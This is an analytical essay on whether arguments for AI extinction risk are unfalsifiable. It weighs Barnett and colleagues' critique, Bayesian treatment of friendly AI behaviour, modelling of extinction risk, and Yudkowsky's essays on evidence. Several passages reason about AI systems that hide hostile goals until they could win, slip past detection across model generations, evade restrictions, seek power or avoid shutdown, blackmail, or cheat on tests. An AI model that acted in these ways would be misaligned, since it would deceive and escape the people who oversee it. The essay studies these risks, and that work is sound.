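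People can support stopping AI development without holding the supposedly religious beliefs. Torres, who calls the TESCREAL ideas a dangerous religion, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain to happen eventually if advanced technologies keep developing at the present rate.

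## The claim that it is unfalsifiable

Some critics compare Yudkowsky's case to religion solely because of its method, not because of his hopes or followers. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is closer to theology than to science. The three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They have a business reason to want the book to be wrong, so their factual claims need checking, but a reader can judge their argument about method without trusting them.

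The critics call the book "theological" because Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence, and instead reason at length about idealised, enormously powerful beings that do not exist. The critics do not mean that the book sounds religious or that it is wrong. They consider belief in a flat Earth wrong but not theological, because it starts from things people have seen and misinterpreted. The book explains its concepts through parables and rarely defines them. In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, about 800 words go to a dialogue between two alien creatures and more than 1,400 to the story of the chatbot Mink. The argument also allows only two endings, alignment or extinction, with no room for partial solutions or muddling through.

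Barnett and colleagues ask that a prediction about superintelligence follow from a theory that has evidence behind it. They call a theory of how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about systems nobody has built. But they say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Both sides now accept that someone can reason from a well-supported theory to an event nobody has observed, which narrows the dispute a good deal.

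The complaint about parables is the easiest to answer. S.K., a LessWrong user, replied to the essay point by point and summarized most of the book's chapters in a sentence or two each. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphor "an unfortunate quirk" that hurts how people receive the argument. If the argument still holds when summarized this way, it doesn't depend on the parables, though they may make some readers more confident in it.

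*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) offers some evidence on the complaint about long abstract chains. It used language models to split guests' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into premises, and to label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgment. Pessimistic conclusions rested on significantly more premises. But on the same topic, pessimists and optimists used much the same mix of types, so the pessimists' longer chains were no less factual in form. The models counted a premise as factual if the speaker asserted it as fact, so they gave that label both to AI researcher Yann LeCun's claim that designers can control how AI behaves and to computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control a superintelligence.

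### Andreessen's version in 2023

Marc Andreessen had made a cruder form of the charge on the same podcast in 2023. Truong and colleagues reconstruct it premise by premise. Language models extracted the premises, some of which Andreessen left unspoken, so the steps are not in his words:

- Arguments that AI threatens human existence have no testable hypothesis, no predictive model and no way of being falsified.
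- Claims like that are religious speculation, not science.
- Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the claim that AI will destroy humanity is extraordinary.
- The arguments contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI capable enough to destroy the world and yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule would derail it.
- Arguments that are both unfalsifiable and contradictory are unfounded speculation.

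The charge of contradiction applies to stories in which a machine misunderstands an order and carries it out too literally. It does not apply to Yudkowsky's argument, in which the AI understands what its designers meant and has no reason to care. Calling a claim religious because it is untestable depends on how one defines "religious", and that definition would also make a historian's conjecture about a lost document religious. How extraordinary the claim is depends on the prior one gives it. Barnett and colleagues drop the charge of contradiction and ask for predictions about the AI systems that come before a superintelligence, which is a more reasonable request than Andreessen's.

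### Three meanings of "unfalsifiable"

People call a claim unfalsifiable for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Some claims fit any possible observation. In 1857 the naturalist Philip Gosse proposed that God had created the world recently, with the fossils already in the rocks. He therefore expected the world to look old, and no discovery could have counted against his proposal.

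Other claims can be refuted, but only later. Edmond Halley predicted that a comet last seen in 1682 would return around 1758. His claim was scientific from the start, even though he died in 1742 and nobody could check it until the comet reappeared.

A claim can also escape refutation because its defenders revise it after each result. Chemists once held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When they learned that metals gain weight as they burn, some proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. One such revision can be legitimate, but after a series of revisions that predict nothing new, the theory explains results only after they are known.

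Humanity's long survival alongside a superintelligence would contradict Yudkowsky's conclusion, so it is more like Halley's than Gosse's, although nobody would be alive to confirm it if it came true. The phrase "functionally unfalsifiable" is a complaint about having to wait for that test. Barnett and colleagues also make a charge like the one made against phlogiston theory. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, did not predict that AI with today's command of language would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along. They leave open whether the two men reinterpreted their old claims or had always been too vague to be wrong. If true, this is the most damaging charge in the essay, and readers can check it by comparing what Yudkowsky wrote, and when, with what happened.

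The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu makes a related charge, that people who warn of AI catastrophe retreat when pressed on whether machines have intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares do use a weak notion of intention, in which Stockfish wants to win. Stockfish beats people without any inner life by persistently getting round obstacles, and their argument depends only on this kind of persistence. They would be retreating if the argument required a richer kind of wanting and they gave it up only under questioning. The charge is stronger against the book's fiction, because a reader who pictures Sable as a schemer with a mind like a human villain's may come away more convinced than the weak notion justifies.

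Part of the Mechanize essay counts against its own title, because Barnett and colleagues argue there on factual grounds that the analogy between training and evolution fails. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, directly adjusts all of the network's parameters. They therefore expect a trained AI to resemble its training much more closely than people resemble what evolution selected for. They compare the AI to a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, and who will very reliably come to think so too.

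S.K. objects that teaching people to condemn extramarital sex has worked much less well. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues doubts that developers have such fine control. Developers choose a fairly simple formula for scoring the output and a rule for adjusting the network, rather than each parameter, and the commenter thinks instructions that short would easily fit into DNA. Experiments on existing models can help settle who is right by measuring how closely a network's behaviour in new situations follows what its trainers intended. If it followed very closely across many kinds of training, step two of Yudkowsky's argument would lose much of its support. This part of his case is therefore open to evidence, whatever he would say about the results.

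### The coworker's cookies

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Many goals could lead an AI to act friendly, and they think most of those goals would end badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be plotting to poison everybody, but without specific evidence of a plot, the poisoning hypothesis is implausible. They think the idea that today's AIs are hiding murderous aims is implausible for the same reason.

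Bayes' rule shows why people in the office can eat the cookies without worrying. Suppose one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, and poisoners and generous people are equally likely to bring cookies. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability that a coworker who brings cookies is a poisoner remains one in ten million. Even if poisoners were a hundred times as likely to bring cookies, that probability would rise only to about one in 100,000. In either case, the cookies are not evidence of kindness. People eat them because they know from long experience that coworkers almost never poison each other.

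Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences. If safe and dangerous AIs, too, are about equally likely to behave in a friendly way (a likelihood ratio near 1), then seeing friendly behaviour should barely change anyone's estimate. Someone who began with a 1 percent probability of hidden danger stays at about 1 percent, and someone who began with 60 percent stays at about 60. Calling the danger "implausible" is then a statement of a prior. The cookie example makes a low prior feel natural because it takes that prior from a population of humans. Whether anyone can justify a particular prior for AI is a separate problem.

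The example also differs from the book's main claim. A poisoner conceals a plan, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect an AI whose tendencies make it helpful now but not later, and which need not hide anything in the meantime. Bob, the would-be dictator in their own example, is a closer comparison. His cookies might be safe and still be a poor guide to how he would use absolute power.

Barnett and colleagues make a stronger point about the amount of good behaviour. They wrote in 2025 that users rarely if ever catch an AI system plotting to kill everyone. Millions of people use these systems every day, in situations that never came up in training and often with new tools. If systems with hostile aims would reveal them even occasionally, that record is strong evidence against such aims. S.K. replies that no known model could take over or survive without human help, so it would gain nothing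 by trying. On this view, a hostile model and a harmless one would behave alike, and the likelihood ratio goes back to about 1.

S.K.'s reply is coherent, but no amount of good conduct by a system before the day it could win would reassure anyone who accepts the reply. People who rely on it should therefore name some other finding that would lower their estimate. One example would be finding that a method of reading a network's goals from its internal workings is reliable on models whose goals researchers already know.

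Yudkowsky and Soares may also seem inconsistent, because they discount friendly behaviour but cite cases of blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery as support for their theory. (They call such behaviour alien and Barnett and colleagues reply that it is all too human, but that is a separate dispute.) Bayes' rule does allow a failure to count for more than a success. Suppose a model with badly aimed goals misbehaves in 1 percent of tests and a well-aimed one in 0.1 percent. A failure is then ten times as probable if the goals are badly aimed, while a success is about 0.991 times as probable and so barely changes the odds. Still, if the tests are independent, about 250 successes cancel one failure. A list of failures also means little without the number of tests that produced it, so Barnett and colleagues are right to bring up how rare such behaviour is.

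### Whether "it will stay friendly" is any better tested

As evidence that people can make AI safe, Barnett and colleagues point to OpenAI's language models, which became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI achieved this by releasing models, watching what went wrong and patching it, without any grand solution to alignment. This is real evidence about the method, but all of it comes from systems too weak to resist their makers. Nobody has tested whether an AI built this way would stay friendly or kill everyone once it could overpower humanity.

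Optimists have one advantage here because the trend they cite can be checked against every new model. If models became harder to control as they became more capable, the optimists would soon be publicly proven wrong. Pessimists who expect trouble only near the end don't face that test with each release. But the optimists' advantage lasts only until an AI could win a conflict with humanity, and beyond that point they are extrapolating too.

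A commenter under the Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues thinks that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the behaviour they describe may not appear until systems are very capable, or may be trivial to counter until then. When researchers do produce the behaviour early, the commenter adds, critics dismiss the experiment as a toy, although it was only meant to show that the behaviour is plausible. This is a fair complaint about critics who ask for evidence and then reject whatever they are given, but the commenter does not supply a number.

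If neither forecast has passed the decisive test, the consequences of being wrong also matter. S.K. imagines a superintelligence with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and an 80 percent chance of creating a utopia, and says building it would still be a bad idea. Someone could accept that and also agree with Barnett and colleagues that the book fails to establish near-certainty.

### Why a simple model may leave out the danger

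Nobody can safely test the claim by experiment, but theorists might study a mathematical model instead. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what such a model would have to contain, and take no position on whether the danger is real. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their extreme version is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, leads to human extinction. It concerns an agent with unlimited power to pursue its goal, so someone can accept it and still think that no real AI will come close to having that power.

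They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice has built one that points straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. To judge Bob's argument, Alice and Bob need a model in which the Moon moves, though it doesn't have to simulate the whole flight accurately. In a model where the Moon stands still, the rocket lands every time, so that model can't test Bob's objection.

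Kovarik and colleagues then take a typical argument that AI would cause human extinction. In this argument, people cannot specify their values perfectly, an AI with an imperfect goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, and humans need those surroundings to live. Restrictions would not hold a sufficiently powerful agent, because the real world offers many ways around them. From each step, Kovarik and colleagues derive a property that any useful model must have, and they add the condition that someone has at least tried to make the model realistic.

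| What the model must have | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Things people care about are not ready-made parts of the model | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can change or dismantle almost anything | An online conference space whose furniture is inert |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst event is a crash |
| The agent has at least one way round its restrictions | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
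| Its makers tried to represent the real problem | Chess, used as a model of a medieval war |

They use the example of a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle to show how an agent could get around a restriction. The robot could persuade a person to act for it outside the circle, turn some of its own parts into a second robot not covered by the order, or rub out the chalk. A model that simply forbids the agent to cross the line assumes away the problem it was supposed to study.

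To prove anything rigorously, experts must find a strategy for each goal and show that it is close to the best possible. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world. Every property in the table makes a model harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all of them would be too complex for proof. Experiments might require increasingly powerful AI, which is what people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI could be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

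If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the lack of a proof that AI is dangerous is little evidence either way, because we would expect to lack one even if AI were safe. Their result doesn't support Yudkowsky either, since a simple model in which the AI kills everyone may fail the same conditions as one in which it behaves safely. They also only conjecture that a complete model would be unsolvable. They allow that researchers might divide the question into smaller ones and solve those separately, and that a model too complex for proofs could still be used for experiments.

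Kovarik and colleagues derive the difficulty of modelling the danger from stated features of the problem, without claiming that the danger exists. This separates their argument from theology, although a critic may feel that an invisible danger is what a theologian would offer. Anyone who built a solvable model with all five properties would prove their argument wrong.

### Whether there is only one try

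How long the claim remains untestable depends on what comes between today's systems and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers can test ideas about alignment only before an AI is able to kill everyone, but that these ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try." Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safer by fixing what went wrong in each version. If parents used genetic engineering to make each generation more intelligent, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat all unenhanced humans, but people could learn from the many generations in between.

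Barnett and colleagues' best example is Microsoft, which nobody can switch off like a tool but which could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people observe the problems and correct them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies a similar argument, which it calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, as one of three key arguments in the popular media against treating AI as an existential risk.

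Like Kraus, Clara Collier objected in her Asterisk review of the book that Yudkowsky and Soares give little argument for a sudden leap in AI ability. Their claim that humanity gets only one try depends on that leap. A commenter on the Forum version of the essay by Barnett and colleagues recalls that Collier and the philosopher Will MacAskill also complained that the book had not updated the case enough for the past decade's advances in deep learning. The two complaints are connected. In Yudkowsky's older picture, a program rewrites itself and soon far surpasses humans, which would produce a sharp break. Developers have so far improved language models through a series of releases, in which a sharp break is less obvious.

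Yudkowsky and Soares answer that slow progress would not help much. They say that if people tried to enslave a brood of dragons, it would hardly matter how fast the dragons grew, because once mature they would all nod to one another and roast their keepers. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. They are right that the story is not evidence, but it does make the logical point that behaviour can change suddenly even when ability grows smoothly. A prisoner who gets a little stronger every day may not try to escape until he can overpower the guard.

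Another commenter on the Forum cites the real case of early humans, who were more intelligent than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until a further gain in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* cause havoc across the globe. This shows that power can lag behind intelligence and then catch up quickly. It is weaker as a guide to AI, because other animals did not inspect early humans and could not retrain them.

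Microsoft is an imperfect comparison too. Other companies, courts and governments of similar or greater power hold it in check, and it consists of people who would die along with everyone else. One thing LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about is whether anything will hold a misaligned AI in check in the same way. Truong and colleagues trace the disagreement to three sources. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, starting with systems about as smart as a cat. He also thinks well-behaved AIs could be used against rogue ones, and that countermeasures will appear as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves, and he denies that past experience of recoverable mistakes applies where there is no second chance. Truong and colleagues describe these as researchable questions. That seems right for the speed of progress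 and for contests between AI systems, but less so for whether past experience applies, because a decisive test would be the catastrophe itself.

The middle range provides a warning only if dangerous systems reveal themselves while people can still stop them. Suppose ten successive generations of AI have dangerous aims, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of acting on them too early and getting caught. The chance that all ten go undetected is then 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. If each has only a 1 percent chance of getting caught, the chance that all ten go undetected is about 90 percent. Barnett and colleagues in effect expect clumsy systems that make mistakes, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect patient ones, and a smooth rise in ability is compatible with either view.

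S.K. illustrates the bad case with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company improves its AI through several versions. The third-generation model is already misaligned, but nobody notices because its developers cannot read its reasoning. They discover the problem only with the fourth, and *AI 2027* acknowledges that they might not discover it even then. A fictional scenario cannot show that this will happen, but *AI 2027* does describe a condition that would justify more optimism. If the first AIs able to automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice. Developers can check that condition on each new model, long before anyone faces a superintelligence.

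Developers who noticed a problem would still have to correct it. If they train a model until it stops writing down plans to deceive them, they can't tell from its transcripts whether the training removed the aim or taught the model to hide it.

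## The standard of evidence its defenders use

When nobody can test a claim in time, people can either suspend judgment or estimate its probability from what they already know. Yudkowsky has argued for estimating the probability since 2007, in a series of blog essays on science and probability. The essays contain little about AI, but they set out the standard by which he and his defenders want people to judge his case.

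### Evidence that courts and laboratories leave out

In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that your friend the police commissioner tells you in confidence that Wulky Wilkinsen runs the city's organised crime. He points out that you would then be foolish to insult Wulky, so the remark must be strong evidence. A court still would not jail Wulky on the commissioner's word. If courts jailed everyone a commissioner accused, they might catch many real crime bosses at first, but that power would attract corruption, and a growing share of the prisoners would be innocent. Courts therefore admit only some of the evidence that ought to change a reasonable person's mind.

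Yudkowsky thinks science does the same. He defines scientific knowledge as generalisations that anyone can check by running a new experiment. Readers can believe his statement that he was wearing white socks at 8:33 p.m. on 18 August 2007, but they can't repeat the observation. They also can't verify that Alexander the Great existed without relying on writers such as Plutarch. Yudkowsky doesn't want to abolish this strict rule, which keeps a shared pool of knowledge reliable, but he argues that a belief can fail the test and still deserve confidence.

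On this view, people choose scientific standards, such as the threshold for a publishable result, for practical reasons, but Bayes' rule determines what counts as evidence. In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky called the first idea dangerous without the second, because people could then treat everything as a matter of choice.

Yudkowsky's *When Science Can't Help* discusses questions that will matter a great deal later but nobody can test now. His main example is cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Nobody has revived a cryonically frozen mammal, but Yudkowsky argues that missing evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that we would expect to see the evidence if the claim were true. If snake oil cured cancer, doctors would have reported amazing recoveries, so the lack of such reports is strong evidence against it. Gaps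 in the fossil record are much weaker evidence against evolution, because animals rarely fossilise. Present technology couldn't revive a cryonically frozen mammal whether or not cryonics works. Yudkowsky compares people who wait for a revival to a patient who won't get into an ambulance until it has reached the hospital.

He adds that an experiment refuting someone's theory sometimes looks like "Your entire species has just been wiped out!" The theory might be that a certain AI was safe.

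This reasoning answers people who reject a claim merely because no experiment supports it, but it gives no reason to believe the claim, since many false claims are also hard to test. "Blind Empiricism", a chapter of Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, also criticizes people who distrust theory in general and would rather just try things. Trial and error is a bad way to find out whether a machine will kill everyone, though it works well for choosing a website's layout, where a bad choice does little harm. But anyone who rules it out needs a theory good enough to replace it.

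### Judging a machine that nobody has built

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines, built atom by atom, that could repair living cells. Some people called the idea pseudoscience because nobody had ever seen such a machine. Yudkowsky replies in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* that Drexler was extrapolating from standard physics. He argues that anyone who says a simulated molecular gear would behave differently in reality must either find a flaw in the simulation or invent new laws of physics.

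Yudkowsky compares the critics to someone watching the Wright brothers. Every earlier powered flying machine had crashed, so an onlooker might have predicted that theirs would too. But "flying machines crash" is a loose verbal summary of past cases. A quantitative theory of aerodynamics that explained exactly how the earlier machines crashed would also predict that the Wrights' machine would fly, and at what speed. Yudkowsky says that when such a summary conflicts with a deeper theory, people should trust the theory.

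Yet he refuses to call Drexler's claim scientific. Nobody had calculated the behaviour of an entire nanofactory atom by atom, and abstract reasoning sometimes goes wrong even when it starts from the best theories. He calls belief in nanotechnology a best guess and "merely rational". (His own forecast of when it would arrive was much too early, but that is a separate question from whether physics allows it.)

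One commenter under the essay objected that the physicists who planned the LIGO gravitational-wave detector had followed curves already established by experiment, whereas Drexler's molecules would have to cooperate in unprecedented ways. This is a good reason to trust an extrapolation less the further it goes beyond what people have tested. Another commenter, Stuart, suggested three questions to ask about any unbuilt technology and gave his own answers.

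| Technology | Did anything like it exist? | Did people understand that thing? | Could known techniques approach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight in 1200 | Yes, birds | No | No |
| Flight in 1900 | Yes, birds | Yes | Yes, with gliders |
| Space flight in 1950 | No | Does not apply | Yes, with rockets |
| Nanotechnology in 2007 | Yes, enzymes | Partly | Probably |
| AI in 2007 | Yes, human intelligence | No | No |

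Stuart therefore put AI in the same position as flight in 1200. He had become less sure by 2012, and by 2020 he had abandoned the comparison. His questions are about whether people can build an intelligent machine, and that has become much less doubtful since he asked them. Yudkowsky's forecast also depends on what goals the machine will have.

### What could play the part of physics

Some of Yudkowsky's case does rest on tested physics, such as the speed at which transistors switch. For his second step, that training produces unintended goals, the nearest thing to a physical law is the rule for gradient descent:

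new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which small changes to the parameters would increase the error fastest, so the training rule moves them in the opposite direction. Engineers know this rule exactly, and applying it repeatedly usually reduces the error on the training examples. But many networks can have equally low error, including one that tries to help people and one that only tries to win their approval. Nobody has a theory that predicts a network's goals from its training data the way aerodynamics predicts an aircraft's speed.

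"Training produces goals that miss their target" is a verbal generalisation by the standard of Yudkowsky's own nanotechnology essay, closer to "flying machines crash" than to aerodynamics. So is the optimists' claim that AI systems have become easier to control and will therefore stay that way. Neither side has grounds for near-certainty without a deeper theory for choosing between these generalisations.

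### Evolution as evidence

Proponents offer the analogy with evolution in place of such a theory. Barnett and colleagues objected that selection could act only on the genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, while an adult brain has about a hundred trillion connections. Selection therefore could not set each connection and could shape people's wants only through fairly general instructions.

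Proponents answer that developers can have fine control over a network's parameters without controlling its goals. Gradient descent, like natural selection, responds to how well something performs. Our ancestors ate fruit because it tasted sweet, and they did as well as they would have if they had eaten it to have healthy grandchildren. Likewise, adjusting every parameter can make a network match its training examples very closely without determining why it does so.

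The strength of the analogy depends on who is right about the genome. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether training usually misses the intended goals. If it does, she would expect evolution to have missed too, say with 90 percent probability. If modern training usually succeeds, she might still give evolution a 60 percent chance of missing, because it had such crude control. Since evolution did miss, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and her probability rises from 50 to 60 percent. If she thinks the size of the genome makes little difference, she might replace the 60 percent with 10 percent, which raises the ratio to 9 and her probability to 90 percent. If she thinks the genome's size fully explains why evolution missed, both figures are 90 percent and her probability stays at 50 percent.

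Even with the most generous of these figures, she ends up far below 99.5 percent. Evolution is a single case, and nobody can rerun it with a larger genome. But it does show that a process selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another.

Experiments on gradient descent bear on the question more directly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the far right anyway. It had learned the wrong goal despite the researchers' direct control over every parameter, which supports the proponents. But the mistake became much rarer when the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, which supports those who expect developers to correct such faults as they find them.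 The researchers could make that correction because they knew which two goals to tell apart, whereas the developers of a superintelligence might not know what mistakes to look for.

### The request for evidence in 2010

In 2010 a LessWrong member who donated to Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, asked its other supporters what their confidence was based on. The member could follow many of the arguments and found them consistent, but noted that fiction can be consistent too. To the member, the institute's estimates seemed to support one another without being based on any data. The member wanted to see the data and the formulas, and wanted outsiders to review the work. The member also asked why, if the danger was real, prominent people such as Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not doing everything they could to warn the world.

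One supporter replied that evidence includes more than the results of past experiments, and that only a madman would run an experiment that might destroy the world. Yudkowsky first wanted to know whether the questioner had done the reading. Another member saw this as part of a habit of dismissing criticism by doubting the critic's credibility, which could leave the institute hearing only from people who already agreed with it. A member who posted further criticisms that year added in 2014 that the institute had changed substantially and the criticisms no longer applied.

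The questioner's puzzle about silent experts is now much weaker, because Geoffrey Hinton and other leading researchers give such warnings. Critics still ask for models and outside review. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people worried about AI had no formal model of how the catastrophe would happen, while people worried about climate change had many that anyone could examine. He urged those worried about AI to submit their arguments to refereed journals.

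In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that in certain simplified environments, under most possible rewards, an agent does best by keeping its options open, which can include avoiding shutdown. This supports part of Yudkowsky's third step. But the theorem applies to agents that always take the best action for a given reward, and a trained network need not do that. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model containing every relevant feature would be too complex for proofs of this kind. Reviewers could still check the separate parts of the argument and find assumptions an author made without noticing.

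### Long chains and separate routes

Another reader in the 2010 discussion asked Yudkowsky whether each step in his reasoning was so probable that the product of their probabilities was still close to 1. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If each step has a 95 percent chance, the result is about 77 percent. To reach 99.5 percent, each step would need a probability of about 99.9 percent.

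The steps of an argument are often related, however, so the probability of each should be judged on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Someone who assumes that an AI is far more capable than humanity should also think people are less likely to be able to correct it. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump's win does not prove that the estimate was too low, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he first seemed, so even odds at the fourth may be too low. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

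Proponents also reply that several routes can lead to the same outcome. If there are three independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 33 percent chance, the chance that at least one leads there is about 70 percent. But routes often share steps. If all three require training to have produced the wrong goals, which has an 80 percent chance, and are otherwise independent, the total falls to about 64 percent. Adding more routes that share this step could not raise the total above 80 percent.

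This reply works best for the question of how an AI might take over. An AI that could not start a pandemic might still succeed by breaking into computer systems or persuading people to help it. But having many ways to take over does not make an AI more likely to have that goal.

One can also calculate the probability of survival this way. Soares has argued that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires five independent successes, each with an 80 percent chance, its probability is 33 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 67 percent. Both calculations use the same arithmetic, so we cannot tell which outcome is more likely just by splitting one into steps. Someone still has to show that each step is necessary and defend its probability.

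Yudkowsky told the reader that his positive arguments were short and that answering objections took up most of the length. He said he expected bad goals simply because most possible artificial minds would not be friendly and the obvious methods of making one friendly fail. This removes several steps from the argument, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on how likely training is to produce one of the friendly minds.

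### Hallquist's charge and Alexander's reply

The blogger Topher Hallquist brought these complaints together in *LessWrong against scientific rationality* (July 2015), where he wrote that, in Yudkowsky's essays, "attacking mainstream scientific rationality was always the entire point." Some of LessWrong's own language is open to that reading. *Science Isn't Enough*, an introduction to a selection of the essays, describes the scientific method as better than what came before but "crude, inefficient, and inadequate" to stop people wasting years on doomed research.

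Hallquist accepted that a perfect reasoner might not need the rules of science. But people are not perfect reasoners, and he compared throwing out the rules to abolishing the police because Superman would make them unnecessary. Most people depend on a peaceful society for their safety, not on their skill at fighting. He thought that hard questions might likewise be beyond anyone who works without institutions in which experts check one another. He also did not believe that amateurs could progress faster than specialists just by deciding to.

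Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), showed that Hallquist had misdescribed some of Yudkowsky's views. Hallquist wrote that Yudkowsky was sure cryonics would work, but Yudkowsky had given an 80 to 90 percent chance only to the core technology working. He had declined to estimate the chance that humanity would last long enough to revive anyone, and called that the weakest link. In a LessWrong survey, people who had signed up for cryonics gave it an average chance of 12 percent. They had signed up because they thought a small chance of a very long life was worth the price.

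On the main charge, Alexander argued that Yudkowsky wants to add to the rules of science. Yudkowsky's story in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* supports this. As a teenager, he had a theory that consciousness came from exotic loops in time, and he made sure it made a testable prediction. By the usual ideals of science, he could have spent ten years testing it and earned praise for admitting it was wrong. He came to think that testability was far too low a standard, because it didn't stop him from choosing a foolish theory.

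People already go beyond the official rules, and Alexander gives an example. A well-conducted analysis of many experiments on psychic powers found positive results that would occur by chance less than once in eight billion times. That easily passes the normal statistical test, yet most scientists don't believe in psychic powers, because they consider them so improbable to begin with. He also describes asking two of the best psychiatrists in his state how to treat patients and getting opposite answers. His patients could not wait fifty years for better studies, so he had to judge the evidence himself.

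These examples show that following the rules of science still requires judgment. They are less helpful for superintelligence, because scientists who doubt psychic powers rely on a great deal of tested physics and biology, and a psychiatrist can see whether a patient improves. Alexander himself finds Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck" much of the time. He also accepts that a community willing to consider strange ideas will sometimes adopt bad ones.

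In a further reply, Hallquist gave the example of the neoreactionaries, a group nostalgic for monarchy and white supremacy that had gained a foothold on LessWrong. When he pointed out plain factual errors in a leading neoreactionary's work, people told him that was just how the man was. This is one critic's account, but it illustrates his fear that a group that prides itself on reasoning would excuse mistakes an ordinary fact-checker would catch. He objected to the method more than to the worry about AI. According to Alexander, Hallquist had himself given money to reduce AI risk when few experts took the cause seriously.

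### What guards against self-deception

According to a LessWrong summary of Yudkowsky's essay *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (2008), scientists have to gather overwhelming experimental evidence because science does not trust anyone to be rational. In the essay, he praises the founders of modern science for deciding to trust nobody, including themselves. But he says elsewhere that when there is no clear experiment, a person has to reason to the answer anyway, which science does not trust anyone to do.

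One reader remarked that most of us think we are clever enough to do without the constraint, and that most of us must be wrong. In a later discussion of *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, a commenter asked how anyone could be sure that a calculation of probabilities was not just "different armchair reasoning". In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a departing member blames Yudkowsky's essays for teaching people to think without evidence, and so turning them against progress that could end all human suffering. The hope that progress could do this is at least as speculative as the fear of AI catastrophe.

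Bayes' rule prevents some inconsistencies, but someone who wants a particular answer can still choose a prior and likelihood ratios that lead to it. Without an experiment, other checks are needed.

One standard is criticism by people who would be glad to find a mistake. When Yudkowsky wrote about quantum mechanics, he relied on several thousand readers, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, not having told him the physics was wrong. This is a reasonable check on a subject with textbooks, where some readers already know the right answers, but nobody knows the right answers about the goals of a superintelligence. Critics can still find contradictions in his arguments and false statements about existing systems, but their silence on the rest is much weaker evidence that he is right.

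People can also test their judgment by making forecasts on questions that do get answered. If events that someone gives an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time, we have some reason to trust that person's confidence. But skill at forecasting elections and product launches may not carry over to an event unlike any other, and a good record at 80 percent gives little reason to trust a claim of 99.5 percent. People can also write down in advance what they expect from the next generation of AI and what would make them less confident. This is the closest substitute for an experiment, because it stops them from deciding afterwards that they had expected every result.

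How strict these checks should be depends on how people want to use the conclusion. The commissioner's word was enough reason to avoid insulting Wulky, but not enough to imprison him. Changing career because of Yudkowsky's argument is like avoiding Wulky, since most of the harm from a mistake falls on you. A treaty that shuts down research around the world is closer to prison, because governments would impose it on people who reject the argument. Yudkowsky says courts are strict because power attracts people who abuse it, and that reason also applies to whoever would enforce such a treaty.

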